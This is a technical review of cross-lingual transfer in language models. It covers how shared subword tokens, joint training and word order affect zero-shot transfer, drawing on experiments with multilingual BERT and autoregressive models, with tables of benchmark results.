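# Do language models trained on one language learn abstractions that carry over to others? The evidence from cross-lingual transfer experiments

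## The question and the competing explanations

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when a language model uses in one language something it learned in another. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from their context. Developers first pretrain it on a large body of ordinary text and can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of a task. If all the labelled examples are in English and the model can then do the task in Hindi, the transfer is zero-shot. L1 conventionally means the language that the model learned first or has task examples in, and L2 means the language that the ability has to carry over to.

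Cross-lingual transfer is useful in practice because labelled data exist mostly in English, and nobody is going to collect them for every task in every language. It also raises the theoretical question of what a model must have learned for transfer to work. Pretraining on both languages together may have linked them. Or text in one language may be enough to teach a network features that fit other languages, because people everywhere talk about the same world and build sentences in partly similar ways. A language-general abstraction is a feature or computation learned from one language that a model can use on another without relearning it. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a finished multilingual model, so researchers have studied the parts of such models separately.

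### The parts that the experiments change

Before text reaches the network, a tokenizer cuts it into subword tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The full set of tokens is the model's vocabulary. Most of the early experiments build on Google's BERT, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The embedding matrix is a table with one row for each token. Each row holds the vector that represents the token when it enters the network (768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT). To this vector, the model adds vectors that encode the token's position and whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of the input. The result passes through the transformer body, which has twelve layers in the smaller version. In each layer, the vector at every position takes in information from the vectors at other positions. An output layer then turns the final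 vector at a position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Only the two ends of the network depend on the vocabulary. The body receives vectors, not spellings, so an experimenter can replace the English embedding matrix with a Spanish one and leave the body unchanged. An experimenter can also give two languages separate vocabularies, so that the English "a" and the Spanish "a" have different rows. The languages usually still share a few special symbols, such as the markers BERT uses to start every input and to separate two sentences.

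During pretraining, a masked model such as BERT has to recover a random 15 percent of the tokens from the words on both sides. Of these tokens, 80 percent are replaced with a mask symbol, 10 percent are replaced with a random token from the vocabulary, and 10 percent are left unchanged. An autoregressive model, such as those in the GPT series, predicts each token only from the tokens before it. Most of the early experiments on transfer, from 2019 to 2022, used masked models. Today's chatbots are autoregressive, so the older results needed to be tested again on that kind of model.

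### From English training to a French test

The usual test of zero-shot transfer is *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), a dataset in 15 languages. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. *Myanmar XNLI* (Htet and Dras, 2025) prints one premise in English and French. The English premise is "You don't have to stay there." The hypothesis "You can leave" follows from it, "You need to stay in that exact spot!" contradicts it, and "You can go home if you want to" is neutral. The French premise is "Vous n'avez pas à rester là", and the hypothesis "Tu peux partir" follows from it. The English and French versions share almost no tokens except the apostrophe and the full stop.

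Suppose a model has been pretrained on raw text in English and French. Researchers add a small classifier, a matrix with one row per label, which multiplies the final vector at the front marker to give a score for each of the three answers. They fine-tune the classifier and the network together on about 392,000 English pairs, then test them on French pairs, where guessing would get 33 percent right. The classifier has learned to divide up the vector space from English alone, so it will label a French entailment correctly only if the network gives it a final vector in the region where English entailments fall. Since fine-tuning included no French, whatever brings the two languages into the same region must come from pretraining. Researchers call it alignment of representations when words or sentences with the same meaning in two languages get corresponding vectors.

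To build XNLI, Conneau and colleagues collected 7,500 English sentence pairs, hired professional translators to put them into 14 other languages, and copied the English labels. Copying the labels seems to have introduced little error, since bilingual annotators recovered the original label for 85 percent of a sample in English and 83 percent in French. But some labels can be guessed from single words, which affects every result that relies on XNLI. A translation of "no", "not" or "never" is among the top two cues for contradiction in every language, and classifiers that read only one sentence of each pair had reached 53 percent on the English corpus on which XNLI was modeled. A model could therefore do much better than chance in L2 by matching a handful of words, so an XNLI score in the fifties is weak evidence that it has learned anything deeper.

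Partly for this reason, Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama (2019) introduced a harder test, XQuAD, in *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations*. It consists of 240 paragraphs and 1,190 questions from SQuAD, an English question-answering test, with human translations into ten languages. The model must mark the part of the paragraph that answers the question. The score, F1, measures how much the words in its answer overlap with those in the correct answer. Keywords alone help less on this test because finding the exact answer requires some understanding of the L2 sentence's structure.

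### Multilingual BERT

In late 2018 Google released multilingual BERT, or mBERT. It has BERT's architecture and training procedure, but it was trained on text from the Wikipedias of 104 languages, with a shared vocabulary of about 120,000 tokens. Pretraining one network on several languages at the same time is called joint training. Nothing else in the training setup connected the languages. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) stresses that there was no parallel corpus (text paired with its translation) and no objective designed for that purpose. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) points out that the input was not even labeled by language.

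mBERT transferred between languages without being trained on translated sentences. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, fine-tuned it on English data for five tasks and tested it on 38 other languages. On XNLI, its accuracy was 82.1 percent in English, 73.8 in French, 69.3 in Chinese, 60.0 in Hindi and 50.4 in Swahili, and it averaged 66.3 over all 15 languages. Conneau and colleagues' system, which was trained using translated sentences, averaged 65.6. Translations still helped, since adding them to the training of a similar 15-language model raised its average from 71.5 to 75.1.

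Pires and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on part-of-speech labels in Urdu, which is written in Arabic script, and tested it on Hindi, a close relative written in Devanagari. The model labelled 91 percent of Hindi words correctly, although none of its labelled training words were in Devanagari. From English to Japanese, which has a different word order, accuracy was only 49 percent. mBERT's scores on XQuAD also varied widely by language, from 88.9 in English to 75.5 in Spanish and 42.7 in Thai.

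Researchers had reason to be surprised. Earlier methods explicitly trained models to align languages. Conneau and colleagues, for example, trained each L2 encoder to reproduce the vector that a fixed English encoder gave to the sentence's translation. mBERT is trained only to predict hidden words, and a network that processed French and Hindi separately could in principle predict them just as well. Training on pooled text from several languages had also not worked reliably before. In *A Study of Cross-Lingual Ability and Language-specific Information in Multilingual BERT*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020) note that it often fails to align older, static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, especially for words that the languages do not share. In their own comparison, BERT did no better than the static methods with 200,000 sentences per language, but far better with a million.

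Aligned representations can still encode which language a text is in. Wu and Dredze trained a simple classifier on the vectors inside mBERT, and it identified the correct language out of 99 about 96 percent of the time, at every layer they tried. The vectors seem to encode language alongside meaning. Pires and colleagues took 5,000 English sentences with their German translations and computed the average difference between the two sets of vectors. When they added that difference to an English sentence's vector, the nearest German vector was the correct translation more than half the time, in all but the lowest layers.

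Most leading models today also learn from many languages together, as Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, observe.

### Three explanations and their predictions

Pires and colleagues proposed that tokens common to many languages act as anchors. Numbers and web addresses occur in text of every language, and "DNA", an example from Wu and Dredze, has a similar meaning even in languages as different as English and Chinese. The model uses the same embedding vector for such a token in both languages. On this account, tokens that often occur beside it must fit that vector, which draws them closer together across the languages. The effect then spreads to their neighbours, until the two languages lie close to one common space.

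Wu and Dredze found evidence consistent with the shared-token explanation. For each target language, they computed the percentage of tokens in the test set that also occurred in the English training set. This percentage correlated with transfer at above 0.5 in four of the five tasks, all except XNLI. The correlation is a poor guide to causes, however, because languages that share many tokens with English also tend to share its word order and grammar. It also doesn't separate two possible effects of a shared token. The token may have acted as an anchor that aligned the languages during pretraining, or it may carry labelled information directly across during fine-tuning, as when a model learns from English examples that "Madrid" is a place and the name then appears in a German test.

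Pires and colleagues tested how much transfer depends on labelled tokens reappearing in L2. They had models pick out names in 16 languages and measured the overlap for each pair of languages by dividing the number of word pieces that occur in names in both the training and the test data by the number that occur in either. The original English BERT depended on this overlap throughout, and its F1 fell to nearly zero between different scripts. Multilingual BERT scored between 40 and 70 even for pairs with almost no overlap, so labelled tokens that reappear in L2 explain little of its success. This result doesn't weaken the anchor hypothesis, because digits, punctuation and web addresses had already occurred in many of the languages during pretraining, regardless of the overlap between names.

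Another explanation attributes transfer mainly to joint training itself. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) argues that a network with too few parameters to process every language separately does better to reuse the same parameters across languages, which it can do only if the languages' internal representations are similar. Joint training also gives the languages the same position vectors and special symbols. And when masking replaces a word with a random token, that token can come from another language. In the paper's experiments, all of these factors contributed. On this account, shared words may help transfer but aren't necessary for it.

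According to Artetxe and colleagues, the consensus at the time was that shared tokens serve as anchors and joint training spreads their effect, producing deep representations that hold across languages. They proposed instead that a monolingual model, pretrained on text in a single language apart from stray text in others, already learns abstractions that fit other languages. They supported this by giving an English model new embeddings for L2 while keeping its body fixed.

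The explanations come apart when an experimenter removes one ingredient at a time.

| If transfer rests on… | Shared tokens removed, joint training kept | Joint training removed, shared tokens kept | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| anchors | it collapses | it weakens, but may survive where L2 training starts from the L1 model | it collapses |
| joint training in one network | it survives | it collapses | it collapses |
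| features that each language yields alone | it survives | it survives, once something connects L2 to the model | it survives, on the same condition |

Removing shared tokens can provide evidence against anchors, but it cannot distinguish joint training from monolingual features, since transfer should survive under either explanation. Distinguishing them requires an experiment without joint training. Researchers must then connect L2 to the network in another way, through new embeddings, further training or a map between two models, which leaves open how much of the transfer comes from the connection itself.

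Shared tokens can act as anchors even without joint training. If a model learns English first and Spanish afterwards, the tokens common to both start Spanish training with the vectors they learned from English. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on grammatical rules that follow the nested structure of a sentence. Transfer nearly vanished when the two vocabularies had no tokens in common, and 1,000 shared tokens were enough to restore it by late in training. Other experiments have found transfer with no shared vocabulary, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still calls the role of overlap "particularly contested". Several causes may well combine, so when an experiment removes one of them, it matters how much transfer drops as well as whether it drops.

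### What "transferable abstractions" can mean

The claim that monolingual models learn transferable abstractions can mean at least four things, and evidence for a weak version is easily mistaken for evidence for a strong one.

In the weakest sense, abstractions "carry over" if the weights of a model trained on one language (L1) are a good starting point for learning another (L2). To test this, researchers continue pretraining the model on L2 text, with every weight free to change, and compare it with a model that started from random weights. If the L1 model does better, its L1 training was useful for learning L2. But the benefit may come from something as unspecific as weights of a suitable size or a tendency to attend to nearby tokens, and the features learned from L1 may be gone by the end of training.

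A stronger claim is that the L1 body works for L2 unchanged. To test this, researchers freeze the body and train only a new embedding matrix, so the model must process L2 with computations learned from L1. But the new matrix is large. At the sizes Artetxe and colleagues used, 32,000 tokens with 768 numbers each, it has 24.6 million adjustable values, so training can put every L2 token wherever the frozen body handles it best. Success shows that L2 can fit into a body shaped by L1, but not whether a model trained only on L2 would have learned the same features.

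Testing whether it would requires two models, one for each language, trained separately and sharing no parameters. If both learn the same features, their vectors for translated sentences should differ only by some simple transformation. Zhou and colleagues look for a rotation, a matrix *W* that preserves every length and angle, such that *xW* lies close to *y* when *x* is the vector of an English sentence and *y* is the vector of its German translation. The map has to be simple because a flexible enough one could match the vectors even if the models had learned different features. For vectors of 768 numbers, a rotation has about 295,000 degrees of freedom, roughly a hundredth as many as the new embedding matrix. However, they fit the rotation on translated sentences, which aren't needed to learn new embeddings.

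Two models could arrange meanings similarly but compute with them differently, so even a good geometric match may not show that one model can use the other's vectors. The strictest definition of transfer requires a mapped vector to play the same role in the other model. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took the internal state of an English model as it processed a prompt about a country's capital, rotated it, and wrote it into a German model processing its own prompt. In most of their trials, the German model then completed its sentence with the capital that answered the English prompt, so the rotated vector held content that the German model could use.

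## Do shared subword tokens explain transfer?

If shared tokens explain transfer, it should collapse when two languages have no tokens in common. Researchers test this by respelling one language's text or renumbering its tokens, which removes the overlap but leaves the words, grammar and content unchanged. Accuracy in L2 fell by about a point in 2019 and 2020 tests of masked models, but fell nearly to chance in 2025 tests of autoregressive models.

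### Removing shared tokens and little else

*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* removes the token overlap between English and Spanish by changing every character in the English text. The experimenters added one large constant to the Unicode number of each character in the English Wikipedia and called the result Fake-English. It keeps the word order and word frequencies of English but shares no characters with any other Wikipedia, including punctuation and digits. A model can't undo the shift because it never receives the Unicode numbers. The experimenters pretrained one model on Fake-English and Spanish, fine-tuned it on XNLI examples in Fake-English and tested it in Spanish. They then compared it with a model that went through the same steps with ordinary English in place of Fake-English.

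The shift has a small flaw: BERT's tokenizer may split English and its clone in different places. It treats the hyphen in "dry-cleaning" as punctuation and gives it its own token, but it doesn't treat a shifted hyphen as punctuation. Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, avoided the problem by tokenizing the text first and then adding a constant to the token numbers.

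Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, turned this into a method for choosing which tokens stay shared. Suppose the original vocabulary has *N* tokens, numbered from 0 to *N* − 1. Some of them occur in the text of both languages, and the experimenter picks a set *O′* of these to keep in common. Each token number *x* then becomes *x′*:

*x′* = *x* + *N*, if the text is in L2 and *x* is not in *O′*

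*x′* = *x*, in all other cases

A small example vocabulary has ten tokens, so *N* is 10. The English text uses numbers 0 to 5, for "the", "sees", "hot", "my", "actor" and "pie". The Spanish text uses numbers 4 to 9, for "actor", "pie", "el", "del", "ve" and "rojo". Both languages use "actor", which means the same in each, and "pie", which means "foot" in Spanish. The phrase "el pie del actor" (the actor's foot) starts out as 6, 5, 7, 4.

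| Tokens kept in common | "el pie del actor" becomes | Distinct tokens in use |
|---|---|---|
| "actor" and "pie" | 16, 5, 17, 4 | 10 |
| "actor" | 16, 15, 17, 4 | 11 |
| "pie" | 16, 5, 17, 14 | 11 |
| none | 16, 15, 17, 14 | 12 |

Changing the number for "el" from 6 to 16 has no effect, since no English text uses number 6. In every row of the table, the tokenizer splits the text at the same places, and each word is as frequent in each language as before. The embedding matrix grows, however, because a token that was shared now has two rows in the matrix. In the English–Spanish models of Kallini and colleagues, the vocabulary grew from about 108,000 tokens with full sharing to 196,000 with none, and the model grew from 168 to 236 million parameters. The extra matrix rows add capacity, but each row gets less training, so the researchers see no built-in advantage for either setting.

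### Masked models lose about a point

Replacing English with Fake-English, a clone that shares no subword tokens with other languages, made little difference in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*. With English as the source, XNLI accuracy was 72.3 percent in Spanish, 66.4 in Russian and 60.1 in Hindi. With Fake-English it was 70.9, 65.7 and 59.6, a loss of between 0.5 and 1.4 points. The Spanish result is the most informative, since Russian and Hindi are written in other scripts and shared fewer tokens with English to begin with. In name recognition, Fake-English did slightly better than English for Spanish and Hindi, though not significantly, and about three points worse for Russian. The paper also tested transfer between Fake-English and English. After fine-tuning in Fake-English, the model got 78.0 percent of XNLI right in Fake-English and 77.5 percent in English, so nearly everything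 it had learned about the task carried over.

Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) reached much the same answer with a different method in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*. They trained eight-layer masked language models on English paired with French, Russian or Chinese, and gave each language its own tokenizer of the same fixed size. In one version, a string that occurred in both vocabularies, such as "DNA", had one embedding shared by both languages. In the other, they added a language prefix to every token to keep the vocabularies separate. Without shared tokens, XNLI accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.1 percent in French, from 68.1 to 67.5 in Russian and from 68.9 to 67.7 in Chinese. Parsing accuracy also fell by about a point, while the average score for named-entity recognition rose by a point.

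They then added anchors by using a bilingual dictionary to replace up to 15 percent of the words in a training batch with translations. XNLI accuracy rose from 68.3 to 72.1 percent in Chinese, but by less than half a point in French. More anchors evidently help when the languages are far apart. But the replacements also show which words are translations of each other, while ordinary overlap shows this only for words that happen to look alike.

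In contrast, Artetxe and colleagues found that models without shared tokens did better. They trained masked language models with BERT's architecture, each on English and one other language. One series used a joint vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for both languages, and another used disjoint vocabularies of 32,000 tokens each. XNLI accuracy averaged 70.4 percent with joint vocabularies and 71.1 percent with disjoint ones, while XQuAD F1 averaged 64.9 and 67.0, respectively. Each model was trained only once, so the XNLI difference alone would be weak evidence.

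They attribute the gain from disjoint vocabularies to effective vocabulary size, the number of tokens available to each language. In a joint vocabulary, most tokens occur in only one of the two languages, so the languages have to share the 32,000 places. A language with fewer places has its words cut into smaller and less meaningful pieces. Their models for 15 languages support this explanation. As the joint vocabulary grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, average XNLI accuracy rose from 65.0 to 70.5 percent and average XQuAD F1 from 54.5 to 65.7. But this means that switching from joint to disjoint vocabularies changed both token overlap and effective vocabulary size, so the larger vocabularies may have offset some harm from removing the shared tokens. The experiment by Wu and Conneau's group is the cleaner test of overlap because each language kept the same vocabulary size throughout.

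It is also doubtful that a larger vocabulary improves transfer itself. English gained 0.8 points on XNLI from the disjoint vocabularies, as much as the average over all languages, although English needs no transfer. On XQuAD, however, English gained only half a point, while the average rose by two. *Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) provides a more direct test, using 39 autoregressive models with a billion parameters each, some trained on one language and some on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. The tokenizers all had 64,000 tokens but were fitted to text in 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer that covers 419 languages has few tokens for each.

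To measure transfer, von Rad and colleagues compared how well two models predict text in the target language. One had seen only that language, and the other had seen the same amount of it plus an equal amount of English. If *L* is the prediction error per byte of text, transfer is

(*L*<sub>one language</sub> − *L*<sub>two languages</sub>) / *L*<sub>one language</sub>

Both models use the same kind of tokenizer, so any general benefit of better tokenization largely cancels out. Averaged over the language pairs, transfer with each tokenizer was within half a percentage point of the overall mean. With every tokenizer, adding English helped French, barely affected German, and hurt Arabic and Chinese. But alignment improved as the number of languages fell from 419 to two. For English and German, the first layer where at least 90 percent of sentences were closest to their own translations moved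 from layer 13 to layer 10. The larger vocabularies in the 2019 experiment may therefore have helped mainly by making the model better at each language. This is an inference, because predicting text is a different test from answering Spanish questions after English fine-tuning.

Overlap mattered a great deal in one masked-model result. Deshpande, Talukdar and Narasimhan (2021), in *When is BERT Multilingual?*, made altered copies of English, French, Arabic and Hindi and trained a small masked model on each original with its copy. They compared zero-shot transfer to the copy with the score after fine-tuning in the copy itself, which is roughly the best that transfer could achieve. When only the script differed, the two scores were nearly equal. When the word order also differed, the lack of shared tokens lowered F1 on part-of-speech tagging by more than 40 points. Across their language pairs,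 transfer on XNLI correlated strongly with how well the token embeddings matched (rank correlation 0.94).

These results suggest that a masked model can match up two vocabularies from their patterns of use alone if those patterns are similar enough, and that anchors matter more as the languages diverge. The results are harder to reconcile with those for Fake-English and Hindi, which also differ in word order but lost only half a point on XNLI. Neither experiment tests why, but the task may be part of the reason, since a model can label many XNLI pairs from keywords, whereas a part of speech depends more on a word's position.

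### Autoregressive models lose almost everything

Kallini and colleagues trained 24 autoregressive models, one for each combination of six language pairs, all including English, and four overlap settings. Each model had 12 layers and 85 million parameters apart from the embeddings, like the smallest GPT-2, and processed 6.6 billion tokens. The text came from CCMatrix, a large collection of web sentences matched with their translations. The researchers shuffled and interleaved the sentences and applied the renumbering formula to an existing multilingual tokenizer. After training, they fine-tuned the models on English examples and tested them in L2.

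In two of the four settings, the languages shared only half of the tokens they naturally have in common. In one, they shared the half whose meanings were more similar in the two languages, and in the other they shared the rest. The table gives percent accuracy on XNLI and F1 on XQuAD, which doesn't cover Swahili.

| L2 | XNLI, all shared | XNLI, similar half | XNLI, dissimilar half | XNLI, none shared | XQuAD, all shared | XQuAD, none shared |
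|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 42.7 | 52.8 | 7.5 |
| German | 69.4 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 35.0 | 45.1 | 5.1 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 36.4 | 26.1 | 2.7 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 32.9 | 29.6 | 6.1 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 49.3 | 43.5 | 33.8 | – | – |

Guessing scores 33 percent on XNLI, so without shared tokens the models transferred hardly anything to Arabic, Swahili or German, and only a little to Spanish. The XQuAD results are even clearer, since an F1 of 3 to 8 means the models almost never found the answer. English accuracy on XNLI stayed between 75 and 79 percent in every setting, so the models without overlap had learned the task. They failed because they could not transfer it to L2 or because they had not learned L2 well enough. Fine-tuning them in L2 as well, as Deshpande and colleagues did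 with their clones, would distinguish these explanations.

This experiment removes more sharing than the word "overlap" may suggest. Of the roughly 78,000 distinct tokens in the Spanish text, more than 73,000 also occur in the English text, which is too many for real cognates to account for. Web text in one language is full of names, quotations and stray words from others, and in the Chinese and Arabic data, the shared tokens with matching meanings are often English words mixed into the sentences. With full sharing, an English word in an Arabic sentence has the same embedding as in English text, so the model can learn how it relates to the Arabic words around it. Renumbering removes this link by giving the word a separate embedding, as if it were an unknown Arabic word.

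The grammar experiment in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* also used autoregressive models of GPT-2's smallest size, and transfer again nearly vanished without shared tokens. It tested whether models make a verb agree with its subject when another noun is closer, as in "Dogs on the donkey play the cello". The researchers trained some models on L1 text with many sentences of this kind and others on L1 text without them. They then froze the body and continued training the embeddings on English text from which they had removed such sentences. Shared tokens started with their L1 embeddings, while renumbered tokens started with new ones. If the rule carries over from L1, the models trained on such sentences in L1 should choose the right verb more often in English.

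In the most informative condition, L1 was also English, so the two "languages" differed only in how their tokens were numbered. With all tokens shared, evidence in L1 raised accuracy by 5.5 points, from 56.0 to 61.5 percent. The gain was 5.8 points with 1,000 shared tokens and only 0.8 with none. Differences between languages can't explain why the gain was so small without shared tokens. Giving each renumbered token the vector of the original would have been a good solution, but training on 400 million tokens of the second "language" evidently didn't find it, or found something that predicted the text well without preserving the rule. Even the largest gain is small, and the researchers don't extend the result to models that learn both languages at the same time.

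### Does a shared token need a shared meaning?

On the anchor hypothesis, "actor" should be a better anchor than "pie", because the words near it in English and Spanish have related meanings. A token with two unrelated meanings might even align unrelated words. To test this, Kallini and colleagues took 100 occurrences of each shared token in each language, ran the sentences through an existing multilingual model, XLM-R, and averaged the token's vectors within each language. They ranked the tokens by the cosine between the two averages, which is near 1 when the vectors point the same way, and split the list in half.

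Sharing either half of the tokens was much better than sharing none. For Spanish and German, which half was shared made no significant difference on XNLI. For Chinese and Arabic, it made a large difference. In Arabic, sharing the similar half gave 61.1 percent on XNLI, against 49.4 for the dissimilar half, and an XQuAD F1 of 29.0 against 9.5. Frequency doesn't explain this advantage. The two halves contain the same number of distinct tokens and cover about the same share of running words in Arabic text, 10 percent for the similar half and 8 for the dissimilar one. In English text, the dissimilar half covers more than three times as much as the similar half. If sharing frequent tokens were enough, the dissimilar half should have done at least as well.

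The title *False Friends Are Not Foes* claims more than the figures support. "Dissimilar" means the lower half of a ranking, and in English–Spanish that half covers 77 percent of the English text and 67 percent of the Spanish. It must include many very common tokens as well as false friends like "pie", and some of those common tokens may be used similarly enough in both languages to serve as anchors. In Turkish, sharing only the similar tokens gave 56.1 percent on XNLI, significantly more than the 49.5 percent from sharing all of them. Sharing the dissimilar tokens too can apparently hurt transfer, although the two Turkish models scored about the same on XQuAD.

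The vectors inside the models show how a misleading anchor works. For each language pair, the researchers took the 500 shared tokens with the most similar meanings and the 500 with the least similar, then measured how close each token's English and L2 vectors were in a middle layer. When the languages shared all their overlapping tokens, the vectors were much closer for tokens with similar meanings. When Turkish, Chinese, Arabic or Swahili shared only the dissimilar half with English, the vectors were closer for tokens with different meanings. Sharing a row in the embedding matrix had outweighed the evidence from context. For Spanish and German, the two groups were equally close.

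Some matching of meanings remained even without shared tokens. The similar group was still closer than the dissimilar group by 0.5 to 1 standard deviations, compared with 1.3 to 2.5 under full sharing. Yet these same models scored close to chance in L2, so a weak tendency for translations to have similar vectors is evidently not enough for a classifier fine-tuned on English to work on the translations.

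In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) examined how a word is affected when Dutch and English share its embedding. They trained small autoregressive models on about 400 million tokens, three quarters of them Dutch. They listed 2,806 word forms with the same meaning in both languages, such as "winter", and 511 false friends, such as "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. Four models differed in which forms shared an embedding across the two languages: all forms that the languages have in common, only the words with the same meaning, only the false friends, or neither group.

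The researchers then measured surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. Lower surprisal means the word is more predictable. They used sentences from experiments with human readers, in which the beginning stays the same and one word changes. For example, "The residents dislike the winter" has a counterpart with "prison", which isn't a Dutch word. People who read English as a second language read words like "winter" faster than comparable words that exist only in English. These words were also more predictable for the models, but only when the two languages shared the embedding. False friends became more predictable too, although they had shown no such advantage in the human experiment.

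Škrjanec and colleagues attribute most of this to frequency. An embedding that two languages share is trained on text from both, so the word appears more often in the training data. Once the researchers accounted for how often each false friend occurs in Dutch and in English, its advantage over the control words was no longer statistically significant. In all overlap experiments, then, some of what looks like transfer may be better-trained embeddings for the shared words, with no effect on the rest of the vocabulary.

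They also found little sign that anchors pull the words around them together, which is the central step in the anchor hypothesis. The averaged vectors of the words before a shared form remained dissimilar between Dutch and English, and changing which forms shared an embedding made little difference. The test was mild, because the manipulation affected at most 4.3 percent of the vocabulary. Names and punctuation stayed shared in all four models, so any effect they have was present in every model. The researchers did not test the models on a task such as XNLI, and the sentence sets were small, with 22 pairs for words of the same meaning and 32 for false friends.

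### Why the results conflict

For English and Spanish, removing the shared tokens lowered XNLI accuracy from 72.3 to 70.9 percent in the 2019 masked model and from 74.6 to 42.7 percent in the 2025 autoregressive model. For English and Chinese, accuracy fell from 68.9 to 67.7 percent in the masked model and from 63.3 to 36.4 percent in the autoregressive one. These results show that transfer is possible without shared tokens, but that training one network on two languages doesn't guarantee it. The experiments differ in several respects, so it is unclear why removing the tokens had such different effects.

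Network size is an unlikely cause. Kallini and colleagues used models with 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, the same as the BERT architecture that Artetxe and colleagues used. The masked models of Wu and colleagues had only eight layers.

The choice of corpus doesn't obviously explain the failure either. Transfer generally improves when the texts in the two languages resemble each other. Dufter and Schütze trained very small masked models on an English Bible and its clone, and scored them by how often the nearest vector in the other language belonged to the correct translation. The score was 0.70 when both languages had the same verses and 0.25 when each had a different half of the Bible. When Wu and colleagues replaced the L2 Wikipedia with general web text, XNLI accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average. CCMatrix consists of translated sentences, which should have made the task easier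 for the autoregressive models. However, its sentences are separate, while Wikipedia has continuous articles. Longer passages on one topic may give a model more clues to what a word means, but that is conjecture.

Training length is a more plausible cause. The models in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* trained for two million steps and those of Kallini and colleagues for 100,000, although each step covered more text in the shorter runs. In the Bible experiments, the two languages became aligned late, after the model had almost stopped improving at word prediction. In the larger of two models, most of the alignment appeared only after the model had begun to overfit its training text. Dufter and Schütze also trained a full-sized masked model on English, German and Hindi with separate vocabularies, for 140,000 steps. It reached 57 percent on XNLI in German and 45 percent in Hindi.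 The Hindi score after two million steps was 59.6 percent, though the two experiments also differ in batch size and number of languages.

Other evidence makes it less likely that the models simply needed more training. In Kallini and colleagues' models without shared tokens, the similarity between English and L2 vectors hardly changed between steps 20,000 and 100,000. The English–Swahili models made almost 29 passes through their small corpus, but accuracy without shared tokens was still at chance. Kallini and colleagues list longer training and other model sizes as open questions.

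Fine-tuning could separate the languages again after pretraining had aligned them. If English and Spanish share no tokens, fine-tuning on English can change the English embeddings and the body while leaving the Spanish embeddings as they were. Shared tokens limit this because an update to their embeddings applies to both languages. Artetxe and colleagues guarded against the problem when they transferred a monolingual model by freezing the token embeddings during fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues also froze the separate parts of their models that had separate embeddings for each language. But *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* follows BERT's usual procedure for XNLI, which updates every parameter, and transfer survived there, so changes to the embeddings can't be the whole explanation. The autoregressive models did have more fine-tuning, with five passes over the XNLI training data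 compared with two in Artetxe and colleagues' experiments, and the researchers chose the final version by its English score. It is unknown whether gentler fine-tuning or frozen embeddings would have enabled those models to transfer.

Even with disjoint vocabularies, languages in a masked model share special symbols and random replacement words. These could also act as anchors, though an autoregressive model has no masks or replacement words. The Bible experiments make it unlikely that these shared tokens are decisive. When Dufter and Schütze gave each language its own special symbols and drew replacement words only from the same language, the score fell only from 0.70 to 0.68.

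The score fell much further, to 0.30, when each language had its own position vectors. Shared position vectors give English and Hindi inputs something in common even when no token is the same. With all three links removed, the score was 0.12, and the full-sized model's XNLI accuracy dropped from 57 to 37 percent in German and from 45 to 38 percent in Hindi. Those figures are close to what the autoregressive models achieved without shared tokens.

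The resemblance suggests an explanation, though this too is conjecture. The models of Kallini and colleagues encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention mechanism, as most recent language models do, and add no position vectors to the embeddings. When the vocabularies are disjoint, the inputs in the two languages therefore share no learned vectors. But the rotation is the same for both languages and may help to align them in another way. And *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* found almost no transfer without vocabulary overlap in models built like the original GPT-2, which does add learned position vectors, although those models learned the languages one after the other.

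The remaining possible explanation is the training objective. A masked model sees the words on both sides of a gap, which may make it easier to learn that two words play the same role in different languages. But none of these experiments trained the same network on the same text with both objectives, so they don't establish that the objective causes the difference in results between masked and autoregressive models.

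## What joint training in one network adds

When one network learns two languages together, they share the same layers and usually the same position vectors, and they must fit into a limited number of parameters. The languages may also resemble each other in ways the network can use. Researchers have removed or varied these factors one at a time, mostly in masked models with disjoint vocabularies, so that shared words can't explain the results.

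### Word order and word grouping

Without shared tokens, a network can match two vocabularies only by how each language uses its words. Frequency is the simplest clue, since a common English word usually has a common translation. *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* tested whether frequency is enough by pretraining models on Fake-English together with random L2 words drawn at their natural frequencies. XNLI accuracy was 35.4 percent in Spanish, 36.3 in Hindi and 34.4 in Russian, barely better than guessing.

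In another experiment they scrambled the word order within each sentence in both languages, by swapping a given share of all the token pairs in the sentence. They scrambled only the pretraining text, not the sentences for fine-tuning and testing. The table gives percent accuracy on XNLI and F1 on name recognition.

| Token pairs swapped | XNLI, Spanish | XNLI, Russian | XNLI, Hindi | Names, Spanish | Names, Russian | Names, Hindi |
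|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.9 | 65.7 | 59.6 | 62.6 | 54.2 | 62.9 |
| 25% | 68.9 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 42.3 | 23.6 | 24.8 |
| 50% | 65.5 | 59.7 | 48.3 | 41.3 | 16.3 | 8.7 |
| all | 62.5 | 53.6 | 43.1 | 39.4 | 16.3 | 2.9 |

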